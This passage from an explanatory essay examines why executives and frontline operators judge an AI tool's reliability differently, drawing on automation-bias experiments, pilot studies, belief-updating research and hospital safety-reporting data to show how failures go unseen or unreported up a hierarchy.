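Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, judging by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and some features partly or completely hidden. After answering, participants usually got advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants were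 told that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index of "AI background". People at the bottom of the index had a 20% chance of switching their answer after advice from the AI, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those at the top.

The study is decent evidence that some exposure to AI goes with more reliance than none, but weak evidence that reliance falls again with a lot of exposure. The 16% comes from a fitted curve, and the published coefficients put it at a perfect index score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest actual score, 0.86, the curve gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The turning point is also uncertain. The curve peaks at about 0.42, although three-quarters of the participants scored below roughly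 0.31, and the raw averages peak earlier, near the middle of the sample.

The index also measures exposure more than understanding. Four-fifths of the score came from having heard about AI and having used it or written code, and the rest came from a two-question quiz. Only 25 people got both questions completely right. Switching answers is also not the same as automation bias, because half of the advice was correct and a person who switched to a right answer had used the system well.

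### The West Point cadets

A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), fixes that last problem by counting the times people followed wrong advice. In May 2025, it gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

Kahn and colleagues defined automation bias as switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong. They measured it only in the easier rounds, where a careful person could find the right answer by checking the aircraft against the guide. Cadets made this error in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, but those rates include trials in which the AI was right and the error was impossible. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex,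 practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI.

The cadets also paid attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They switched their answers in 8.5% of cases when it was labelled as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was labelled as still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Lee and See call this sensitivity "resolution", and the cadets showed much more of it than the public. It didn't make their answers more accurate here, because the advice was right half the time whatever the label, but outside an experiment a well-tested system is usually more reliable.

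A survey of trust alone would have missed these findings, because the two groups scored almost the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59. The cadets were more excited about AI than the public and more worried about its dangers, but much less likely to call it "sinister". The public tended to agree that AI is more accurate than humans, while the cadets tended to disagree.

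The cadets may have resisted bad advice mainly because they could recognize the aircraft. They also scored nearly twice as high as the public on the AI quiz, but once the researchers accounted for which group people were in, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77% right and the public got 52%. Each round had only two possible answers, so the public was practically guessing and had good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill, and differences in skill could still explain the result.

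The two groups differ in other ways too. Members of the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and came from nine countries. The cadets were mostly men, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

The cadets did not appear to be any better than the public at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce aversion to algorithms. The number of trials behind these figures looks wrong. They say they counted only easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. The AI should have contradicted the cadet in about half of those,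 or 262, but the paper reports 516.

The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right the first time and then heard the AI agree had nothing to change. If the researchers counted that as rejecting correct advice, the two groups' similar rates show little about how either group treats good advice. The result for automation bias is more reliable because it counts only people who switched to a wrong answer.

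Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) gives the training more credit than the experiment supports. Nobody assigned some cadets to AI training and others to none, so the training's effect can't be separated from the other differences between cadets and civilians. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the average military at present. The cadets are also at the start of their careers, and nobody yet knows whether they will still check the aircraft as carefully when they are colonels and someone else is looking at the screen.

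### One test across the ranks

Section gives people of all ranks the same test, so its reports come closest to a direct comparison between ranks. In June 2026, it reported results for 5,026 U.S. knowledge workers, scored on their use of AI, their knowledge of it and hands-on tasks such as writing prompts. It rated 5.5% of the whole sample and 3.3% of individual contributors as proficient. On average, managers scored barely higher than the people they managed. The report includes no score for top executives.

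The overall figure is 5.5%, so the higher ranks as a whole must have done better than individual contributors. If individual contributors made up half of the sample, 7.7% of everyone above them was proficient. Managers did only slightly better than their staff, so much of the difference probably comes from directors and above.

That would favor executives only slightly, since more than nine in ten of the people above individual contributors would still have failed. Frequent use of AI also raises the score, and more than half of the top executives in Section's January survey used it every day. An executive who asks a chatbot for summaries each morning would gain points over a claims handler whose employer provides no AI tool, even if the executive can't tell when the summaries are wrong. Section's participants also work for many different companies, so an executive and a handler in the sample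 have probably never used the same system on the same files.

Individual questions are more informative than the combined score. On a multiple-choice question from Section, 82% of the workforce could not identify what an AI agent is. In BCG's survey, only 52% said they had a limited understanding of agents. The samples differ, but many of the people who told BCG they understood agents would probably have failed Section's question. Leaders in BCG's survey also rated themselves much higher than frontline staff rated themselves. If Section published the answers to its agent question by rank, they would show whether leaders do know more.

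### A study that would settle the question

Nobody appears to have given the executives and operators of one organization the same test about the AI system they share. Such a study would not be hard to design. At the insurer with the claim summaries, for example, researchers would first find the true error rate for each kind of file by paying experienced handlers from outside the company to redo a random sample of several hundred files without AI.

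Everyone from the handlers to the chief executive would then estimate those error rates. If the true rates were again 1% for simple files and 9% for complicated ones, an executive who said 5% for both would be off by 4 percentage points on each, and a handler who said 2% and 6% would be off by an average of 2. The researchers would also ask how often handlers open the original file before using a summary, and compare the answers with what they observe. A manager who sits with the team might answer this question more accurately than either the executive or the handler.

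In a second part, everyone would get the same 40 files with their summaries, some of them wrong, and the same time per file that a handler normally has. This would measure how well people detect errors. It should count false alarms as well as missed errors, because someone who rejects every summary misses no errors. Executives would probably do badly because they don't know insurance claims. Including managers who used to be handlers would help separate knowledge of claims from knowledge of AI. A third part should cover what current AI systems can do outside claims handling, where executives might well do best.

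Comparing the ranks would still not explain why they differ. To find out, the researchers could randomly assign some executives to spend a week checking summaries against files and some handlers to study the vendor's test results, then ask everyone to estimate the error rates again. If a week with the files made executives nearly as accurate as the handlers, the gap would come from what people see at work, and a company could close it cheaply. If it made no difference, the cause would more likely be another part of the job, such as the pressure to have a confident answer.

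The main practical difficulty is recruiting enough people. If estimates within a rank vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a 3-point difference between two ranks takes about 45 people in each. Few insurers have 45 executives, so several companies that use the same system would have to take part. They would also have to let outsiders measure the system's error rate, which some may not want to know. The researchers should settle the answer key in advance and should not sell AI training. They should also repeat the test after the vendor updates the model, because handlers who learned the old version's mistakes may keep looking for them when the new version makes different ones.

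## How operators and executives learn what a system can do

Executives and operators see different samples of an AI system's work, so they can disagree about it even when they reason equally well. Executives mostly see vendors' demonstrations and briefings, dashboards of usage figures, and answers to their own requests. Many of those requests are for summaries, the task Elliott thinks AI handles best. Operators see how the system handles hundreds or thousands of specific cases, and sometimes find out whether it was right.

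### How many cases it takes to meet a failure

If a system fails on a proportion p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n cases is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose the insurer's summary tool fails on 2% of files. An executive who watches ten demonstrations has an 18% chance of seeing a failure. A handler who works through a thousand files is almost certain to see at least one and should expect about 20.

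Ten flawless demonstrations are weak evidence that a tool is reliable. A tool that fails on one file in ten would still get through all ten without a mistake 35% of the time. Vendors can also choose which files to show. If a tool gets 1% of simple files and 9% of complicated ones wrong, a demonstration with ten complicated files would include at least one error 61% of the time, but one with ten simple files would do so only 10% of the time.

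Watching someone else can also create a false sense of having learned. Kardas and O'Brien (2018) ran six experiments with 2,225 people, some of whom repeatedly watched others throw darts, do the moonwalk or play an online game. The more they watched, the more they believed they could do it too, but their performance did not improve. The experiments did not involve AI, and they tested how people judge their own skill rather than what a tool can do. The closest parallel is an executive who watches a skilled presenter use a tool and concludes that the staff will find it just as easy.

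When failures are rare, operators may not encounter any, much like the executive at the demonstration. The table shows the chance of encountering at least one failure at two failure rates.

| Cases seen | 2% fail | 1 in 10,000 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 demonstrations | 18% | 0.1% |
| 250 summaries (an executive's year) | 99% | 2% |
| 2,000 files (a handler's year) | almost 100% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 files (500 handlers' year) | almost 100% | almost 100% |

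At the lower rate, 500 handlers would together see about 100 failures a year. About 410 of them would see none, and about 80 would see exactly one, which they could dismiss as a fluke. So operators know common failures best, but rare ones show up as a pattern only in pooled records. An executive who reads a good record could know more about rare failures than any single handler, provided the handlers report what they see.

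Handlers can also pool their experience informally. Ten handlers who compare notes cover 20,000 files a year, which gives an 86% chance that at least one of them has met the rare failure, compared with 18% for a handler working alone. For *Making Sense of AI Limitations*, Übellacker (2025) interviewed seven experts on introducing AI into organizations and concluded that hands-on experience of AI's limits makes people's expectations more realistic, mainly when they also have support from peers. Seven interviews are thin evidence, but the arithmetic is another reason to expect peer support to help.

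The formula assumes that failures are spread evenly, but real ones often cluster. If all 100 rare failures came from handwritten medical notes, and one team of five handled every such file, each member would see about 20 a year. That team would know the problem well, but the other 495 handlers would never encounter it, so an executive who asked a few handlers at random would probably not hear about it.

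### Errors that nobody notices

People learn only from the failures they notice. If handlers notice one failure in four, a tool that fails on 2% of files will seem to fail on 0.5%. They would notice 25 of the 100 rare failures, and pooling their records could not recover the other 75 because nobody wrote them down.

Some errors are also much easier to notice than others. A handler soon hears about a wrong date if the claimant disputes it. But when a summary leaves out a paragraph, nothing on the screen looks wrong, and a handler who never opens the file could miss such omissions every week. That handler would then grow more confident with experience that the tool leaves nothing out.

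Executives who use AI to summarize their own reading have the same problem. If 2% of summaries are bad, someone who reads 250 a year receives about five bad ones. If she checks five of the 250 at random against the original papers, she has about a 10% chance of catching a bad one.

Even operators who handle every case may never learn which decisions were wrong. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers who use AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The five bank workers had to explain an automated system's approvals and refusals to customers. Even after thousands of cases, a banker in that position could still know almost nothing about wrong refusals, because they may find out that an approved customer has defaulted but cannot find out whether a refused customer would have repaid.

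People who don't know a subject are poor at spotting errors from the output alone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read language models' answers to test questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Given one right and one wrong answer, participants who read the models' ordinary explanations would have been more confident in the right one only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities the models assigned internally to their answers were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, so these probabilities contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

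Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a particular risk for an executive reading a polished report on an unfamiliar subject. A claims handler who can check the answer against the open file is much more likely to spot a mistake.

Steyvers and colleagues also found that people overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Part of this may be because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure of. The models got only about half right, so participants who expected ordinary performance would have looked overconfident. The models are also old by now. These factors less easily explain participants' weak ability to tell the models' right answers from wrong ones, because that ability doesn't depend on guessing the average accuracy correctly.

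### What people infer from a few answers

Nobody can try a general-purpose system on every task, so operators and executives must generalize from the answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of how people revise their expectations about one question after seeing a model's answer to another.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their beliefs about one question after seeing the answer to the other. An answer about a television comedy, for example, did not change what they expected on arithmetic. A statistical model fitted to the judgments predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. If people at work behave similarly, operators have more occasions to revise their beliefs than executives do, because they see more failures.

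Vafa and colleagues show that a more capable model can do worse when people choose what to use it for. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic, gives it 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. The user then sees the second model solve hard calculus problems, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds. The second model can do more than the first, but it gets 100 of the 300 questions wrong.

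The researchers found signs of this in eight language models. When the researchers assumed that people would use a model they thought more likely right than wrong, people's expectations matched GPT-4 best. When they assumed that people would use a model only if they were 99% sure it was right, GPT-4 came last, but by a small margin, scoring 0.379 against the best model's 0.392. The result is better evidence that impressive answers can mislead people than of how much they mislead people with today's models.

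Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied what happens when people have many chances to learn. They gave participants 60 mathematics problems in two colors and asked them to assign each problem to a human or to AI. Humans solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. After each choice, participants saw whether their pick had solved the problem. At the end, they decided who should do ten more problems of each color.

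The best policy was to give the blue problems to humans and the green ones to AI. When the AI had a name and typed its answers like a person, 55% of participants chose that policy, and 34% gave everything to the AI. When the researchers presented the AI as an impersonal "black box", 73% chose the best policy and 15% gave everything to the AI. These percentages are rough because each group had only about 60 people, and the researchers had picked success rates that made overuse especially likely.

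Overusing AI hurt participants' results only a little in this case, much less than refusing to use it at all would have. A participant following the best policy would solve 14.4 of the 20 problems on average, compared with 13.2 for one who gave every problem to AI and 10.1 for one who gave it none. The losses from each mistake would be different in work where a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one.

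Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the overuse to people's habit of judging AI by what humans find difficult. An executive impressed by a difficult demonstration could therefore trust the system with easy tasks that it does badly, and an operator who sees it blunder on an easy task could stop using it for hard ones. However, Anthis and colleagues found no clear sign of this effect in their diagram experiment.

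### How far experience changes beliefs

People often learn less from a system's failures than they should. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 U.S. adults worked with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, saw the correct answer every time, and then estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

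The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. In their version, the estimate should move by (f − m)/(n₀ + t) after answer number t. Here f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is the rule's estimate before that answer, and n₀ is the number of past cases that the person's starting belief counts as. They worked out n₀ from how each participant said a single right or wrong answer would change their mind.

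Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. Suppose someone believes that the assistant gets 80% of grammar questions right, and gives that belief as much weight as ten observed answers. She then sees it get three out of ten right. Bayes' rule would lower her estimate to 55%, but if she adjusts only half as far, she ends up at about 68%. The true figure is 30%, and she had immediate feedback on every answer, which few workers get.

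An average can hide the difference between people who learn quickly and people who do not learn at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reports that many of users' estimates did not change after feedback, while those that did change followed the evidence much more closely than the average suggested. Low AI literacy did not explain why some estimates stayed the same. If the same happens at work, some operators may still report the opinion they started with after handling thousands of cases.

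Beliefs also carried over from one task to another in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. People whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. The researchers count any carryover as irrational, which seems too strict. Participants didn't know how much the assistant's accuracy varied between tasks, and success at one task is some evidence of success at another. The habit could still mislead an executive who has used AI only for summaries and has to decide whether it should screen job applicants. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* describes a similar risk, that strong benchmark results can lead practitioners to expect too much on untested tasks.

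People can also underestimate a system they have used. In an experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI system recommended either "over 21" or "under 21". Its "under 21" recommendations were right 80% of the time, but participants estimated 62% in one group and 58% in the other. The first group's average estimate for "over 21" was much closer, at 71% against a true rate of 73%. But this average was accurate only because errors in opposite directions canceled out, and individual members of the group were off by 14 points on average. A company that compared only the average estimates of its executives and its operators could miss most of the miscalibration in both.

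### What experienced pilots did not understand

Operators can become good at using a system without understanding why it behaves as it does. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied airline pilots who used a flight management system, a computer that can fly an aircraft along a programmed route. They received questionnaires from 135 Boeing 737-300 pilots and watched ten crews train on a simulator.

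The pilots soon became proficient at routine operations. But 45% of those who answered the questionnaire agreed that the system still had modes and features they didn't understand, although they had flown the aircraft for an average of 944 hours. That percentage may be too high, since only 15% of the pilots surveyed responded, and an earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots found about 20%. The specific incidents the pilots described are more useful than the percentage.

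In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet, 2,000 feet lower than planned. The pilots leveled off but did not change the cruising altitude stored in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. After the pilots worked out the problem and started the descent, the computer dropped the aircraft at 6,000 feet a minute to catch up with its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

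The computer had followed a rule that the pilots didn't know. They could have flown hundreds of ordinary flights without learning it, because it mattered only when a controller changed the plan. Sarter and Woods add that pilots could work around the features they didn't understand, so they had less and less reason to learn them. Similarly, an office worker who always rewrites the section a chatbot gets wrong may never find out why it goes wrong.

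In a later study, seniority did not help pilots understand the system. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain five cases in which a properly working system had surprised its crew. In the easiest case, the aircraft overshot a turn that a human pilot would also have overshot, and 83% of pilots gave only correct explanations. In the hardest case, which depended on calculations the computer did not display, 21% did. This pattern fits the findings of Dreyfuss and Raux, since pilots understood the machine best where a person would have had the same difficulty.

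Captains had flown an average of 10,854 hours and first officers 2,418, but neither rank nor experience predicted who explained the events correctly. Captains still rated the system as slightly more reliable, predictable and understandable than first officers did. The ratings had some basis, because pilots who found the system predictable tended to give better explanations.

Captains fly the same aircraft as their first officers, so they aren't a direct match for executives. But if seniority raises confidence even among people who see the same kinds of cases, that confidence could do more harm when the senior person sees fewer cases. A confident executive has less reason to ask a handler how the tool fails. Mauro and colleagues did not test whether captains were less willing to take advice, but in Charter's poll, senior leaders were more likely than workers to prefer AI to advice from a knowledgeable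 colleague. At the insurer, that colleague could be the handler who has seen the tool fail.

### When an update makes knowledge out of date

Knowledge of a system's failures can become wrong as soon as the vendor changes the model. Suppose a handler has seen 1,000 summaries from the old version, 20 of them wrong, and the update then cuts the failure rate from 2% to 0.5%. If the handler pools the old and new cases, the apparent rate will take 5,000 new summaries to fall to 0.75%. At 2,000 files a year, that is two and a half years, and by then the vendor will probably have replaced the model again.

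Counting only the new cases would avoid this problem but leave the handler with very few to judge from. Bayes' rule, in the form Biswas and colleagues used, also gives each new case less weight as old ones accumulate. That makes sense while a system stays the same, but when it keeps changing, the weight of old cases can make an experienced operator less accurate than a newcomer.

Just after an update, executives may know more than operators about what the system can do, because vendors brief them on the new version. Operators have more habits to unlearn from the old version, and the most experienced may underestimate the new one most. But a vendor's briefing is unlikely to cover how the new version fails on the company's own files.

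The evidence that people underestimate improved models is mostly indirect, and some research on updates suggests the opposite mistake. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. Both mistakes could have the same cause, since people who are slow to revise their beliefs will underestimate a system that has improved and overestimate one that has become worse.

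Pilots have had practical trouble with updates too. During Sarter and Woods's survey, three slightly different versions of the flight software were in use, and each required some data in a different format. Pilots submitted 54 reports of the computer rejecting their entries because they had followed a procedure that was correct for another version. This often happened when they were short of time, and it sometimes contributed to the aircraft being at the wrong altitude.

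People who misjudge a changing technology can use it too little at first and too much later. Dreyfuss and Raux analyze a theoretical model in which AI improves over time and people judge it by what humans find difficult. In the model, people adopt AI later than they should, and then use it even for tasks that humans do better. At a company that followed this path, executives would be skeptical for too long and then overconfident.

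People who gave up on an earlier model are the least likely to correct their estimates, because they don't see newer models' results. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2024, found that it made up references and never went back has only the 2024 results to judge by. Executives can be in this position as easily as their staff, since many of the executives in the economists' survey never used AI at work.

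## How knowledge of failures gets lost between the frontline and the top

Executives who don't see a system's failures themselves depend on others to report them. Suppose the insurer's summary tool leaves a back injury out of a summary. The executive in charge of claims can learn from this only if a handler notices the omission, realizes that the tool caused it, and reports it. The handler's manager then has to keep it in the monthly summary, and the executive has to believe it. If the failure gets lost at any of these steps, it looks to the executive as if the tool made no mistake.

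### A simple model of the loss

If each level passes on a fraction a of the problems it learns about, then a fraction a^k gets through k levels. For example, if handlers, team managers and department heads each pass on 60%, then of 100 problems that handlers notice, 60 reach the team managers, 36 reach the department heads, and about 22 reach the executive.

| Passed on at each level | After 2 levels | After 3 levels | After 5 levels |
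|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% |
| 60% | 36% | 22% | 8% |

The formula comes from work on the size of firms. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) argued that bosses lose some control with every level they add, and that this limits how large a firm can usefully grow. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out, according to *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015). His argument covered both instructions going down and information coming up, and only the second part applies to failure reports.

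Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Bartlett, who had people pass a story or drawing along a chain. A drawing of an owl became recognizably a cat after 18 people had each copied the previous person's version. Reports can change in the same way. A handler might write that the tool drops injuries when a file has two claimants, and the executive might read that summaries have "occasional formatting issues". Under the formula, that report would count as having arrived even though it no longer describes the failure.

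Larger organizations usually have more levels. If each manager has ten subordinates, a problem has to get past two levels to reach the top of a company with 100 frontline workers, and past four if there are 10,000. If each level passes on 60% of problems, 36% would reach the top of the smaller company and 13% the top of the larger one. Giving each manager only five subordinates would add a level to the smaller company. That could still be worthwhile if managers with smaller teams listened better, but each level would have to pass on 71% of problems, instead of 60%, for the same 36% to reach the top.

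The model leaves out reports that bypass levels. If the executive also learned of one problem in five directly, for example by reading customers' complaints, she would hear about roughly 37 problems in 100 instead of 22. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* extended Williamson's model to include mentoring and dual hierarchies, which give information other routes to the top, and simulated them in organizations with 3 to 11 levels.

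It also doesn't account for repeated reports. If ten handlers noticed the same fault and reported it through ten separate chains, the chance that at least one report reached the top would be 91%. But if all ten had the same team manager, who either accepted the complaint or didn't, the chance would be about 36%, however many handlers complained.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend Williamson's assumption that nobody along the chain corrects lost or distorted information, arguing that a copy can't be more faithful than its original. That holds for a manager who has only the handler's report, but a manager who opens the claim file can correct the report. Leaving out some reports is also part of a manager's job, since an executive doesn't need to hear about every misspelled name. For safety, the important figure is the share of serious failures that executives hear about, which could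 be much higher or lower than the average for all failures.

### Failures that handlers notice but don't report

A handler who finds a wrong date in a summary might blame the tool, the scanned document or their own instructions. The cause is even harder to identify when a colleague wrote the summary with AI and didn't say so.

Hidden use of AI appears to be common. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which helped fund the study. The university team ran it independently. Over half of employees said they avoided revealing when they used AI and presented its output as their own. *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job don't trust it* (Desmarais) puts the figure at 57% and reports that 56% had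 made mistakes in their work because of AI. If both percentages cover the same employees, at least 13% had both hidden their use of AI and made mistakes because of it.

People who hide their use of AI can't report its mistakes without giving themselves away. If someone else finds a mistake, they will probably record it as human error. Hiding AI use therefore makes AI look more reliable than it is and staff look more careless.

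Some employees have good reason to keep quiet. In the same survey, almost half admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, and most used free public tools instead of their employer's. Half also felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI. Employees who feel that pressure may well use AI secretly if their company has approved no suitable tool. Charter's poll found less concealment, but its question was different and it covered only U.S. office workers.

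Even people with nothing to hide often don't report problems. For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) spent 239 hours watching 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of which they chose for their reputation for excellent nursing. They saw 166 problems, such as missing supplies or broken equipment. In 93% of cases, the nurses did what they needed to continue caring for the patient and told nobody who might have prevented a recurrence. For example, one nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit.

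If handlers passed on only 7% of the problems they noticed, and the next two levels each passed on 60%, between two and three problems in 100 would reach the executive. The nurses' figure may not apply to AI, because people may report serious AI errors more often than a minor nuisance like missing linen. But many AI errors are minor nuisances too. A handler can rewrite a bad paragraph in two minutes, while a useful report might take ten. If the report led to a fix that saved 500 handlers two minutes each, the company would save more than 16 hours, but the handler who wrote it would still lose eight minutes.

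Tucker and Edmondson found that the nurses were capable and motivated. They asked nine of them how they felt about working around obstacles, and seven found it gratifying. So some failures probably go unreported because conscientious people fix them.

Fear of blame adds to this. In a survey of U.S. hospitals, 33.8% of frontline staff and 18.8% of senior managers gave answers that showed fear of blame or punishment for mistakes, according to *Perception of patient safety climate in hospitals varies by management level*, a summary by the U.S. Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Mistakes with AI may feel especially risky to report, because the handler who reports that the tool left out an injury might also have to explain why they didn't open the file.

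### What middle managers pass on

Middle managers may have to vouch for a system before they know whether it works. *Middle managers are carrying AI change that executives aren't ready to lead* (Lin, 2026) quotes Susan De La Vega of the consulting firm Korn Ferry as saying that managers end up defending AI mandates they "had no say in". A manager who has spent months telling a skeptical team to use a tool will find it awkward to tell the director that the team's doubts were justified.

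Adoption targets make this worse. If a manager's bonus depends on how many handlers use the tool each week, reporting that it leaves out injuries could lead some handlers to stop using it and cost the manager money. The manager can truthfully report that 90% of the team uses the tool and put off mentioning the missing injuries until another month.

Even a manager with no reason to hide anything has to summarize, and averages can hide the worst cases. Suppose the tool makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 files in March. Of these, 190 are misspelled names that cost $5 each to correct, and 10 are missed injuries that cost $50,000 each. In April it makes 150 mistakes in the same number of files, but 20 of them are missed injuries. The error rate has fallen from 2% to 1.5%, while the cost has doubled to about $1 million. An executive who sees only the error rate would conclude that the tool had improved.

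### Why a higher error count can be a good sign

Executives who receive error counts can misread them, because a count depends on people's willingness to report errors as well as on how many they make. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found this when she studied drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. She expected better-led units to make fewer errors. Over six months, investigators reviewed patients' charts, visited the units and collected confidential reports. The rates they found ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days, and were higher in units whose staff rated their nurse managers more highly, with a correlation of 0.74 between errors and ratings of the manager's coaching.

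Edmondson's explanation is that staff in the better-led units were more willing to talk about errors. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, watched and interviewed staff, then ranked the units by openness. With one exception, his ranking closely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

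Edmondson also separated the errors by how the investigators had found them. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching, while errors also found by chart review had a correlation of 0.31. This fits her explanation, because chart review depends less on people's willingness to speak. But with only eight units, the difference could be partly chance. Edmondson acknowledges that she couldn't distinguish the errors people made from those that came to light, so the study doesn't show that the open units were safer.

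Suppose one team's tool at the insurer makes 40 errors a month and the handlers report 30 of them, while another team's tool makes 80 and the handlers report 8. An executive who compared only the reports would praise the second team's manager and send someone to investigate the first team. Managers would soon learn to discourage their handlers from reporting errors.

Comparisons over time can mislead in the same way. If a company cut its true errors from 1,000 to 400 while raising the share that staff reported from 10% to 50%, reports would double from 100 to 200. To see that the tool had become safer, the company would need to check randomly chosen files, because that doesn't rely on staff reporting mistakes.

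### How hospital managers and frontline staff rate safety

A report that reaches an executive can still fail to change anything, as happened with warnings about the Patriot missile system, the British Post Office's Horizon software and Australia's Robodebt scheme. The best evidence of what senior people believe after this filtering comes from research on hospitals. In *Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals*, Singer, Falwell and colleagues (2008) analyzed answers from 18,361 staff at 92 hospitals to questions about how their hospital handled safety. According to AHRQ, 12.4% of senior managers' answers suggested a poor safety climate, compared with 17.6% of frontline workers' answers. The gap was 4.8 percentage points in the researchers' statistical model. Managers also gave the fewest answers of this kind in the survey reported in *Patient safety climate in general public hospitals in China*.

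About 30% of respondents had encountered unsafe care, and senior managers were about as likely to have encountered it as lower-ranked staff. Fear of blame varied much more by rank, so managers who aren't afraid to admit a mistake may not realize how many of their staff are.

The gap was widest among nurses (11.5% for senior managers and 19.1% for frontline nurses) and much smaller among physicians (16.1% and 17.0%). The researchers suggest this is because most physicians in senior management still treat patients, while nurses who reach that level usually stop. If they are right, the gap depends on contact with the work, and senior managers can keep some of that contact. Physicians may also have more power to speak up at every level, which would leave fewer problems for senior physicians to miss.

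AHRQ reports that hospitals with the widest gaps between ranks tended to have the worst safety climates. Part of this could be arithmetic, because more negative answers from frontline staff would both widen the gap and lower the hospital's overall rating.

Singer and colleagues also compared the ratings with what happened to patients, which matters more for judging accuracy. In *Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals*, a study of 91 hospitals, better ratings from frontline staff predicted fewer events that suggest harm from care, but senior managers' ratings did not predict them. *Perceptions of Hospital Safety Climate and Incidence of Readmission* (Hansen, Williams and Singer, 2011) found the same pattern for readmissions within 30 days at 67 hospitals.

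This is fairly good evidence that frontline staff know more than senior managers about how safe their hospital is. It isn't conclusive, because a hospital has fewer senior managers, so their average rating is less precise and any link with patients' outcomes is harder to detect. Neither study involved AI, and nurses probably see more of the results of bad care than claims handlers see of a tool's omissions.

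### What executives and workers report about AI in their companies

Asana, a maker of work-management software, surveyed 300 executives and 700 office workers in Australia in July and August 2026. Respondents scored how well their organizations used AI and got measurable results from it. Executives gave an average of 75.2 out of 100 and workers gave 58.2, according to Human Resources Director's *Leaders see AI success, workers see friction* (2026). The gap was about 12 points in organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees and about 23 points in larger ones.

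The model of lost reports predicts a wider gap between executives and workers in larger companies, but lost reports may not fully explain that gap. Executives and workers together gave larger organizations 61.7 and smaller ones 64.9. If executives made up 30% of the respondents in each group, they gave an average of about 77 in large organizations and 73 in small ones, while workers gave about 55 and 61. Lost reports could explain why executives were more positive in large companies than in small ones, but not why workers were more negative. James Tidey of Asana suggests that large companies keep buying tools and then struggle to make them work together.

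The Asana survey can't show whether executives or workers were right. Lagonsin (2026), in *Australian executives & workers split on AI progress*, notes that Asana sampled the two groups separately, so they mostly worked at different organizations, and that nobody audited the scores.

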